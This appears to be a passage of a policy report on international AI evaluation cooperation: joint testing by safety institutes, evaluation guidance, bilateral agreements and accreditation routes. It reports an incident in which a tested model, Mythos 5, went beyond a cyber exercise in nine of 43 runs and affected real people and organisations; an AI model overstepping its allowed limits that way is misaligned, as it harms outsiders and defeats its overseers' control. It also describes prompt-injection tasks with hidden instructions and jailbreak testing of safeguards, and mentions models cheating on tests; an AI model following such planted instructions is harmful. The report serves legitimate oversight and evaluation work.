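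For the first half, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi replacing Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were plainly malicious, while others were innocent requests with a harmful instruction hidden in a file or web page that the agent would read. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger closed model behaved safely in about 46% of cases and a smaller open one in about 23%. These rates are far below those of the second exercise, but the models, tasks and pass criteria had all changed, so the drop is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe.

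The Farsi results show how a comparison can mislead even when the tasks match. The smaller model's pass rate on the information-leak tasks was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's annotators suspected that this was because the model was less able to follow the hidden Farsi instructions and run the tools, and they expected it to become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improved. A government that looked only at the pass rate would conclude that the model was safer in Farsi.

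The institutes reported different figures even for a shared set of English results. Canada's chapter gives the larger model's English pass rate as 57.1%, France's gives it as 60%, and neither explains the difference. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the two AI graders disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases on average.

In the hacking half, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models, labelled E and F, ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, then varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about 67.5% of attempts on the easier benchmark, Intercode, and 10.5% on the harder one, Cybench. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt had no significant effect on success overall, and raising the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million *tokens*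 (word fragments) brought almost no improvement.

For about half of Intercode's 79 tasks, whether a model could be said to solve the task depended on how many times it tried. Model F solved 45 of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same with 39.

Some failures had little to do with the models. One prompt named a file that did not exist, which made four of ten attempts fail. In other cases the agent could not download a file that a person could open in a browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. An institute with a better-maintained test environment would probably have reported higher scores.

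The institutes' list of key findings and the British summary also swap the results for two models. The detailed analysis found that Model E did worse as its *temperature*, which sets the randomness of its output, went up, while Model F hardly changed. The charts and figures support this analysis, with Model E's Intercode score falling by 39.1% between the lowest and highest temperatures. The error is small, but another laboratory that relied on the summary would be careful about the wrong model's temperature.

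### The guidance of July 2026

The Network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when members met in Seoul. The guidance is for *third-party evaluators*, outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It builds on a draft from NIST and concentrates on existing tests of ability that software can grade.

The advice starts with validity. Evaluators should decide why they are testing, define the ability they want to measure and explain why the chosen benchmark measures it. They should inspect the questions where possible, and check that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard and that the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. They should also consider whether automatic grading suits the subject, since it can lead testers to measure whatever is easy to score.

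NAAIMES says evaluators should always apply the same scoring criteria and graders to every model, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on their purpose. To see how models respond to a particular prompt, they must keep it fixed. To find out what each model can do at its best, they may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's abilities. This is sensible, but two institutes looking for a model's best performance must then match their effort rather than their prompts, and the guidance does not specify how much effort is enough.

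Testers who keep adjusting a prompt until the model does well on certain questions will get an inflated score on those questions. To keep this out of the published result, they should split the benchmark into three separate parts, with two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. In a benchmark of 100 questions, at most 30 then count towards the published result, so each is worth more than three percentage points. The split is a rule of thumb, and larger benchmarks can use a smaller share for tuning.

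Evaluators should record the settings that affect a score, including temperature, the amount of reasoning allowed and the company hosting the model. They should also record whether safeguards were on, which would matter a great deal for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because their safeguards differ. Evaluators should run several trials per question, state how they combined the results, and compare AI graders with human judgement on a representative sample.

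The remaining advice is about running the test. Evaluators should:

- label each version of the test code, so that others can trace a score to it;
- start with small runs to catch faults;
- keep full logs of the model's and the grader's output, with the model version and settings;
- report margins of error;
- read transcripts for refusals, misunderstood instructions, signs that the model noticed the test, and cheating, such as looking up answers online;
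- compare early results with published scores, in case the hosting firm is running a degraded copy.

Several of these measures would have caught problems in the joint tests. Testers used logs to find the cause of the GSM8K gap, and they might have found the missing file with small trial runs.

The guidance leaves out much of what governments most want to know about frontier models. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, or how much a model helps a person beyond what an internet search would. It also does not explain how to interpret the results. It refers readers elsewhere for most of the difficulties of testing agents, and the members plan to address those difficulties next.

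### Questions the members have left open

In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed five questions on which members and companies had not settled:

- whether every evaluation needs a *risk model*, an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm;
- what to prioritise when money and staff are short;
- which information to share;
- how flexible a report template should be;
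- how to test a whole AI system, such as an application built on a model.

Members answered some of these questions in separate papers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask which results would change a decision, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole applications because these are what people use. These papers are advice from individual members, and the Network's guidance still leaves open how to choose priorities and whether a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice.

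The hardest question for comparability is what evaluators should share. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute wants evaluators to disclose enough for others to understand and trust a result, but would let them withhold sensitive details, such as effective jailbreaks or test questions about biological weapons. The three institutes resolved their GSM8K disagreement by exchanging code and transcripts, which was easy because the questions were school maths. For a weapons test, they would have to exchange this material confidentially, and outsiders would have to trust the results.

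### Shared tools and the OECD roadmap

Shared software removes some accidental differences. Inspect, the British institute's evaluation platform, sends questions to a model, handles errors, records the results and comes with many public benchmarks. Singapore's counterpart is Moonshot. The institutes used both in the first joint test, partly to see how well the two platforms worked together. Singapore ran the second exercise and the fraud tests on Moonshot, while the hacking testers used Inspect's standard format for messages and tool calls. They also used a version of Cybench prepared by CAISI, the American institute, although it was not a listed participant in the exercise.

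If two institutes run the same Inspect file with the same settings, they know they asked the same questions and scored the answers the same way. But each team decides how many attempts to allow and how long to spend on prompts, so two teams can use Inspect with very different settings.

*Hosted on the OECD's AI policy site*, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* places this work in a wider programme. (It gives its authors' opinions, not the OECD's official position.) The five steps are:

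1. balance standard tests with versions adapted to different languages, cultures and uses;
2. test throughout a system's life, since laboratory results may not hold in real use;
3. build a supply of qualified evaluators who can explain their results and protect company secrets;
4. fit the tests to each organisation's role, because a model's developer and a firm that builds on the model need different ones;
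5. develop the tests through an efficient process that draws on many countries and on existing work by institutes and standards bodies.

The joint tests are an attempt at the first step, and the Network's guidance mostly contributes to the third. The roadmap's main argument for shared tests is that they could save companies money. If the EU requires an evaluation and another country only encourages it, a company could still use the same test in both places.

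### Methods without safety levels

A fair criticism of the Network is that it standardises how to measure a model without setting how safe the model must be. Two institutes could follow the guidance fully, get the same score and still disagree about whether to allow the model's release. Before the Network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, urged members to seek consensus on some safety practices, especially safety frameworks. Two years later, the members have produced joint guidance on benchmarks but none on frameworks.

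The members' case for this division of labour is that their institutes are, in the mission statement's words, technical organisations. UK AISI argues that governments and businesses need good measurement for many purposes, and that agreement among expert institutes should make evaluations easier to compare. On this view, the institutes supply the evidence and governments decide how much risk to accept. The Paris Declaration also gave the Network a role in comparing results, but not in setting limits.

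This answer is reasonable, since unelected testers should probably not decide how much danger a country will tolerate. But it is a weaker defence of the current guidance, which leaves out tests of safeguards.

Test methods are also hard to separate from safety levels. Suppose two governments agree that no model may have more than a 20% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would pass at an institute that allows one attempt but fail at an institute that allows ten. The governments would therefore have to agree on the number of attempts as well as the limit, and to choose that number sensibly, they would need to decide what kind of attacker they were worried about.

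## Agreements between pairs and small groups of countries

Governments that want to cooperate on more than shared methods often work with one or two close partners. Since 2024, several have signed AI safety partnerships, which typically cover information sharing, staff exchanges, joint tests and work on standards.

None of the partnerships described here obliges a government to accept its partner's results. Mutual recognition requires a formal decision, such as an approval or a certificate, and the institutes do not issue any. If the British institute finds a model's safeguards adequate, the model gains no legal status in Britain, so Canada has no British approval to accept. The finding may persuade Canadian officials, but they can also ignore it or repeat the test.

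### The US–UK memorandum of April 2024

Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, signed the agreement, according to the US Department of Commerce. The summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) mostly describes what the two institutes "intend" to do. They would develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do research together and explore staff exchanges. The two countries would also work with other governments on international standards for safety testing.

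The institutes would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Contracts matter because institutes test unreleased models under agreements with the companies. If Anthropic's agreement with the British institute kept a finding confidential, the memorandum would not entitle the US government to see it.

UK AISI announced the deal in stronger terms, as an agreement to "share model access and enable expert talent transfers". The government's summary does not mention sharing model access and lists staff exchanges only as something to explore.

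The institutes did more testing than they had promised. That autumn, they tested the publicly accessible model, Llama 3.1, with Singapore. They also jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the evaluations in November and December 2024.

### Testing safeguards in 2025

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, both institutes went on testing and spent part of the year attacking the companies' safeguards.

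The British institute worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users, from May until GPT-5's release in August. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to the institute's findings. According to CyberScoop, the company gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models. The testers concentrated on biological misuse.

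The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of its product, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained some of its classifiers further. CEPA gives a more dramatic account, claiming that every one of these flaws would have let GPT-5 users develop biological weapons. OpenAI's account is probably more reliable because it describes the reports as coming from work on both products and leading to several kinds of fix.

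Anthropic had separate agreements with CAISI and the British institute. Before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, each of them tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks.

The companies published accounts of this work in September 2025. UK AISI said in a short statement that both companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and that its collaboration with CAISI had been successful. A third government could learn from these accounts that testers had found flaws and that the companies had responded, but it could hardly use the accounts to repeat the attacks.

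### One report from two governments

UK AISI and CAISI were still working together in July 2026, a month after the suspension of Fable 5. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. They published the assessment before 27 July, the date by which Moonshot planned to release the model's weights openly.

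The evaluators found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. It could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. But The Decoder reports that it achieved no full exploits in 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved 20.

This is the closest the two governments have come to a shared result, because both endorsed the same findings. But both took part in the test, so neither had to rely on work done solely by others. They also did not need special help from Moonshot AI, because the model was already on the market.

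### The UK–Canada partnership of October 2026

Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) is the only one of these agreements to mention recognition. The table compares it with the American memorandum.

| Subject | US–UK, April 2024 | UK–Canada, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Share it across the institutes' work, subject to law and contracts | Hold regular exchanges; use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
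| Staff | Explore exchanges | Explore exchanges |
| Tests | Develop a shared approach; hold at least one joint test | Explore "coordinated evaluation activities" |
| Standards | Work with other governments on international standards | Collaborate on interoperable standards; identify priorities for common ones |

The British and Canadian governments say they will collaborate on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". If the two countries had interoperable standards for protecting model weights against theft, for example, a company that followed the British standard might satisfy Canadian officials without starting again. Recognising security practices in this way would be useful, but it would not commit Canada to accepting a British finding that a model's safeguards had withstood attack.

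Interoperable standards can differ as long as users can match their requirements, for instance with a *crosswalk*, a table that maps one framework to another. For common standards, where both countries use a single document, the governments promise only to identify "priority areas for future cooperation" and name no standard. ETSI's EN 304 223 is a likely starting point because it originated in Britain, but it does not set a level that a frontier model's safeguards must meet.

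The most practical part of the agreement may be its reference to Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Institutes could use an intelligence channel to share the working jailbreaks and weapons-related test questions that they are reluctant to publish. But the channel would exclude France, Germany and Japan, and the two governments have not said which reports they would send through it.

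The governments of Canada and the United Kingdom have agreed to hold regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and test methods, improve information sharing, and work on standards. They have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, although the partnership is more than two years old. The agreement has no dates or budget. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published the same text under the title *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) during a visit to London by Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon.

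Britain's other recent partnerships appear to be more general. In May 2026, UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share research findings and collaborate on best practice in evaluation. UK AISI summarises the *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security*, from June 2026, as a plan to collaborate so that advanced AI "is developed safely" and its risks are well understood. Neither summary mentions standards or recognition. Singapore, which has done more than most countries to turn joint testing into a standard, took its proposal to SC 42 instead of putting it in a bilateral deal.

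### Access as currency

A government has more to offer its partners if its institute has tested models that their institutes have not seen. Britain's institute cannot compel a company to submit an unreleased model, so it offers expertise in exchange for access. According to CEPA, governments also hold national security information that the companies lack. The institute's skilled testers attack the model and report flaws privately to the company, and the institute gains findings that few other governments have.

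The British institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA. Its research memorandum with Google DeepMind dates from December 2025. Its collaboration with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI.

The UK's access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 was especially valuable because no other foreign government had it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. The model succeeded in 73% of expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to hack its way to hidden data, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step takeover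 of a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. CEPA therefore overstated the result when it wrote that the institute had warned Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure". With only three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

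Still, the institute published this within a week, giving governments that could not use Mythos an assessment from someone other than Anthropic. But the institute's findings go out of date quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and a newer version of Mythos completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

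Testing such models can also go wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AISI test of Mythos 5 with its usual cyber safeguards disabled. The institute had given the model internet access, as was its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this on 4 August, stopped enabling internet access as standard, and described further security changes in October. A government that relies on a foreign laboratory therefore has to trust both the laboratory's scores and its ability to contain a model.

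### The American request of September 2026

The British institute's agreements with companies did not protect its access when the US government objected. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first and explained, "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

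Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without pre-release testing by the British institute, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro. The White House had asked for American testing to come first, not for a permanent ban on foreign testing. But if American testing takes up most of the time before a release, a foreign institute may have to test the model after customers have started using it.

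The administration then dropped the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report relayed by Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither Trump's representatives nor the companies had commented. Two days later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear whether the administration's unpublished testing framework would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The institute's access may be secure again, but it seems to depend on a decision that the administration has never published and could reverse.

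### The "trusted partners" scheme

The June suspension led to the idea of a scheme for friendly countries. At Evian on 16 June, G7 leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, according to unnamed sources cited by Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*. The partners could be countries or companies and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to iTnews.

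On the same day, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed another publication's report that the administration had refused. This is weak evidence of a final decision, because it is secondhand and Human Events is a partisan conservative outlet. Both reports could also be true, since leaders can discuss a scheme that one of them does not yet intend to join.

The scheme that followed was mainly for companies. In July, CNBC's sources said that the administration was now using an initiative called Gold Eagle to decide who could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disagreed. By September, a "trusted partner" programme was giving companies advanced models before their public release.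 The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the programme as poorly understood outside the administration.

Some foreign organisations have gained access, including ENISA, which began testing Mythos 5 in September. But the US government has not announced a list of trusted countries or published criteria for joining one. The G7 idea seems to have become a practice of granting permission case by case.

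Even a complete scheme would only have determined which foreigners could use a model, probably according to how much the US government trusted them. It would not have recognised any test results. A country with an excellent testing laboratory could still have been excluded, and even a trusted partner could have had no say in whether the model's safeguards were good enough.

### Two arrangements with other aims

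In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, an EconoTimes article relaying a Financial Times report, uses "safeguard" to mean protecting AI technology and its supply chain from a rival, not setting safety standards. The article does not suggest that the nine governments will test models or limit what they can do.

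After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. In July, Chatham House had seen promising signs of such talks but thought the race between the two countries would make agreement on safety difficult. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke.

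Countries that would never accept each other's certificates could still use an incident channel, because a false alarm would waste some time, whereas a wrongly accepted test result could put a dangerous model on the market. If China warned the United States that a model had escaped its test environment, American officials could take precautions at once and check the claim themselves. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA he could imagine warnings going to China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

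### Small groups and everyone else

Small groups of countries can work quickly. Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3 in less time than SC 42 allows its members to vote on starting a project. Small groups are also better placed to keep secrets, and few governments would send a working jailbreak for a biological-weapons safeguard to ten partners at once. Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American institutes would benefit from sharing some kinds of information with the whole Network, withholding others and deciding the rest case by case.

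The argument from trust is less convincing than it was. Bradley calls Britain's partnership with the US government "very robust" and credits the Five Eyes alliance. The partnership may be robust in intelligence, but in September the White House still asked companies to withhold their models from the British institute.

Critics object that these deals divide countries into those with access and those without. Chatham House expects talk of "trusted partners" to increase fears of a gap in both AI capability and cybersecurity. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank, says decisions about who may use frontier models are moving from open politics into national security, where outsiders have less chance to argue. Excluded countries can also turn to China. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that every unpredictable American pause pushes governments and companies towards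 Chinese models and gives Chinese firms more influence over standards. China also has a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which Xi promised in July to work with African, Southeast Asian and Latin American countries. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as a counterweight to the United States.

Countries inside these agreements also depend on others. The British institute lost access to a model even though, according to Stan, Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. A University of Surrey white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski calls this kind of danger a "foreign kill switch". They consider it nearly impossible for Britain to compete with American and Chinese developers and recommend running frontier models on local infrastructure instead. This would make it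 harder for a foreign government to cut off a model already in use, but it would not give British testers access to unreleased models.

Legal powers don't fully solve the problem of access either. The European Commission can demand access to models on its market, while Britain relies on voluntary agreements, and a company or the White House can withdraw that access at any time. Yet Britain tested Mythos Preview in April, months before ENISA began work on Mythos 5.

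The criticism about dependence is strongest for access to models. Evidence is easier to share, because once the British institute publishes an evaluation, officials in Nairobi can read it as easily as officials in Ottawa. But the institute chooses what to test. The Network's second joint exercise found weak resistance to jailbreaks in Kiswahili, and Kenyan officials cannot learn from a British report on hacking skills whether the next model has the same weakness. To find out before release, Kenya would need the model itself or a partner willing to run the test for it.

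## The steps by which one country accepts another's assessment

If Kenya asked a partner country to test a frontier model, Kenyan officials would have to decide how much of its work to accept. They could accept the partner's measurements but judge them by Kenyan rules, or accept the partner's rules as well. Governments have long made such decisions about electrical goods, toys and other products, with the help of accreditors and trade law. Little of this system covers frontier models yet.

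### From matching terms to accepting foreign rules

Suppose countries A and B both regulate the classifiers that guard frontier models against requests for help with cyberattacks. A requires a classifier to block 95% of the attacks in a certain test, while B requires 99%. B could accept A's work to five degrees, from weakest to strongest:

1. *Matching terms.* B's officials draw up a crosswalk that shows which parts of A's framework deal with the same subjects as their own. They do not accept any of A's results.
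2. *Adopting the same standard.* Both countries use one document, perhaps with the same test and limit. Each still checks every model itself.
3. *Accepting a test report.* B trusts a laboratory in A to measure how many attacks the classifier blocks. B's officials then compare the figure with their 99% limit and decide.
4. *Accepting a certificate.* B also trusts an assessor in A to compare the figure with B's limit. If the assessor certifies the model, B admits it without judging the figures again.
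5. *Declaring equivalence.* B decides that A's different rules protect people as well as its own do, and admits models that comply with them.

People often use "recognition" both for accepting another country's certificates and for accepting its rules as equivalent, but the two can produce opposite results. Suppose a model's classifier blocks 97% of attacks, which is enough to meet country A's rules but not country B's. Under a classic mutual recognition agreement, an assessor in A applies B's rules to models bound for B, and so would have to refuse this model a certificate. If B had declared A's rules equivalent, the same model could enter B.

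Country B could reasonably accept country A's assessment under a looser limit if A also requires developers to monitor accounts and cut off anyone who keeps trying to get help with an attack. B might conclude that this combination stops as many attacks as its own stricter limit.

Countries don't have to take these steps in order. A government can accept foreign test reports without a treaty, and equivalence is most useful where the two sides have no common standard.

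### What the AI crosswalks match

In October 2023, the United States and Singapore published a crosswalk between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework and software toolkit. According to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), neither government had completed such an exercise with another government before. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other.

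The first crosswalk, NIST (2023), was coarse. Its opening American category, on company policies and procedures, corresponds to items under nine different Singaporean headings. A second crosswalk, NIST (2025), covers generative AI and matches individual actions, but nine American actions correspond to the same Singaporean item, Safety 4.1.1. Some of the nine also correspond to other items. A company that has dealt with Safety 4.1.1 has presumably done something relevant to all nine actions, but it can't tell from the table how much work remains on each.

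The American and Japanese governments compared their frameworks in two stages, first the definitions, in NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, and then the concepts, in *Crosswalk 2*. *Crosswalk 2* covers 39 topics and records "No differences noted" for 33 of them, including safety, risk tolerance and testing, though differences may still exist, according to a footnote. One of the six recorded differences, on adversarial attacks, is important for safeguards. Both frameworks include warnings about these attacks, but the American one also emphasises red teaming.

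Close agreement between two guides doesn't show that either limits risk, because they can match perfectly just by both telling companies to assess it. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, its public list of such comparisons, also warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't imply endorsement or mean that either document fully covers the other. The list includes crosswalks with South Korean guidance and with ISO/IEC 42001; Microsoft supplied the latter.

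### Adopting ISO/IEC 42001

National standards bodies often issue an international standard under their own name. Slovenia did so in May 2026 with SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001, according to SIST (2026), after the European standards bodies had adopted the international text. Singapore has its own edition, SS ISO/IEC 42001.

Developers in Slovenia and Singapore can therefore follow the same requirements for managing AI. But national adoption doesn't oblige Slovenian officials to accept a Singaporean auditor's assessment. They would first want to know whether the auditor was competent, which accreditation is meant to establish.

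### Accreditation

*Accreditation* is an authorised body's formal confirmation that a laboratory, auditor or certifier is competent for a given task. When BSI audits a company's AI management system, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) can check how BSI conducts the audit, but UKAS does not certify the company.

The rules for everyone in this chain come from the ISO/IEC 17000 series. *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French accreditation body Cofrac, lists the standard for each activity. The table pairs the most relevant standards with examples from AI, most of them hypothetical.

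| Standard | Applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | UKAS |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | A laboratory that measures how many attacks a classifier blocks |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | An inspector who examines a developer's safeguards and judges whether they are adequate |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | BSI, when it certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 |
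| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products | A body that certifies one version of a model |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisers of proficiency tests | An organiser that gives several laboratories the same model and compares their scores |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). It covers topics such as auditors' technical knowledge, the length of audits and conflicts of interest. For example, a certifier may teach a public course on AI management if it uses only generic, publicly available information, according to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026) from NABCB, an Indian accreditation body. It may not give a client in-house training, because it might then have to audit its own advice.

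Accreditors began assessing certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 before ISO/IEC 42006 was final. Singapore opened its programme on 17 February 2025 and assessed certifiers against the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). UKAS gave BSI the first British accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that MHM Advisory received the first in Canada.

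### How accreditors vouch for one another

An accreditation from Singapore would be of little use in Canada if Canadians had never heard of the accreditation body that issued it. Accreditation bodies therefore evaluate one another. Experts from several bodies examine another body against ISO/IEC 17011, and if it passes, it can join an arrangement whose members treat each other's accreditations as equally reliable.

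Since 1 January 2026, one organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), has run the worldwide arrangement. It replaced separate organisations for laboratories and certifiers (Global ACI, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*, 2026). Regional groups carry out many of the evaluations. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC) had 222 people for this work in September 2025, including trainees and technical experts (APAC, 2026).

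APAC's arrangement already covers AI management systems. APAC (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for companies and ISO/IEC 42006 for their certifiers. An accreditor has to qualify for each field separately, so membership for food safety or toys does not cover AI. When Global ACI took over, it accepted members only for the fields in which they had already qualified, according to Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions* (2025).

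The members of these arrangements are accreditors, so governments can ignore them. But a government can easily use one. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) contains a clause that regulators can put in their rules. The clause calls for certificates and test results "issued by bodies accredited by an accreditation body that is a signatory" to the arrangement, for the relevant standard and field. A country that adopted the clause would accept foreign results without negotiating a treaty.

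If B used the clause for ISO/IEC 42001 today, it would still know nothing about how well a developer's classifier worked.

Acceptance may also be more limited in practice than the arrangements suggest. BSI (2026) reports that by March 2026 the firm had obtained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from British, Dutch and American bodies. It would have had less reason to obtain three if customers everywhere accepted one, although a firm with offices in several countries may have other motives.

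### Agreements that designate assessors

Governments can go further and promise to accept each other's assessments. In a classic mutual recognition agreement, they first list the products covered and each side's rules for them. The exporting government then *designates* laboratories or certifiers it considers competent to apply the importing country's rules, often on the strength of their accreditation. Once the importing government accepts a designated body, it must also accept that body's assessments. It normally keeps the right to challenge the body's competence and to remove unsafe products from sale.

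Designation makes a foreign government answerable to the importing country for the assessor, which private accreditation does not. If a designated laboratory does careless work, the importing country can complain to that government and, if necessary, stop accepting the laboratory's results.

Some trade agreements contain or refer to arrangements for accepting another country's assessments. The agreement between the EU and Canada, as reproduced in Lewik's *Incorporation of the TBT Agreement*, mentions a separate protocol on accepting conformity assessment results. However, many of these trade rules apply only to goods, including those in the UK Government's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a chapter of Britain's trade agreement with India.

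### World trade rules

The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* is a binding treaty, unlike the summit declarations, and WTO members can bring disputes under it. It deals with *technical regulations*, which are compulsory product requirements, and the procedures for checking compliance. The table applies its main articles on recognition to countries A and B, assuming for now that the agreement covers frontier models.

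| Article | What members must do | What it would mean for B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate | B would need a good reason to ignore a finished ISO/IEC standard |
| 2.5 | Presume that a regulation with certain legitimate aims is no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows international standards | A could challenge such a rule but would have to rebut the presumption |
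| 2.7 | Give "positive consideration" to accepting different foreign regulations as equivalent | B would have to consider A's 95% rule but could reject it |
| 5.1.2 | Make checks no stricter than adequate confidence requires | B should not repeat a reliable test without a reason |
| 5.4 | Base checks on relevant international guides, with exceptions that include national security | B should normally use the ISO/IEC 17000 series |
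| 6.1 | Accept foreign results "whenever possible" if the foreign procedures give equivalent assurance | B could first investigate A's laboratory |
| 6.3 | Members are only "encouraged" to negotiate mutual recognition agreements | A could ask for talks, but B would not have to reach an agreement |

A's best argument is Article 6.1, which requires B to accept results from different procedures if they provide as much assurance as its own. Members must also take into account verified compliance with international guides, for instance through accreditation, as a sign of competence. But B has to be "satisfied" of the equivalence first, and it may limit acceptance to designated bodies. The joint tests of the Network's institutes varied so much that B could easily justify doubts about a foreign evaluation of a frontier model.

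The WTO committee that oversees the agreement has also adopted a list of ways to make accepting foreign results easier. The list, in an annex to WTO (2014), is indicative, so governments can choose among its approaches.

The agreement probably does not cover most frontier models, because an annex excludes services. A robot that runs a model is clearly a product, but a subscription to Fable 5 looks much more like a service. A downloaded file of model weights is harder to classify. Even if these articles don't legally bind B, it could copy them into an agreement with A, since the same questions about competence and equivalent assurance would arise.

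Governments can also invoke national security under the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Article 2.2 lists it among the legitimate aims of a regulation, and Article 10.8.3 lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. One country could therefore refuse to give another the working jailbreaks behind a test result.

### Accreditation for frontier evaluations

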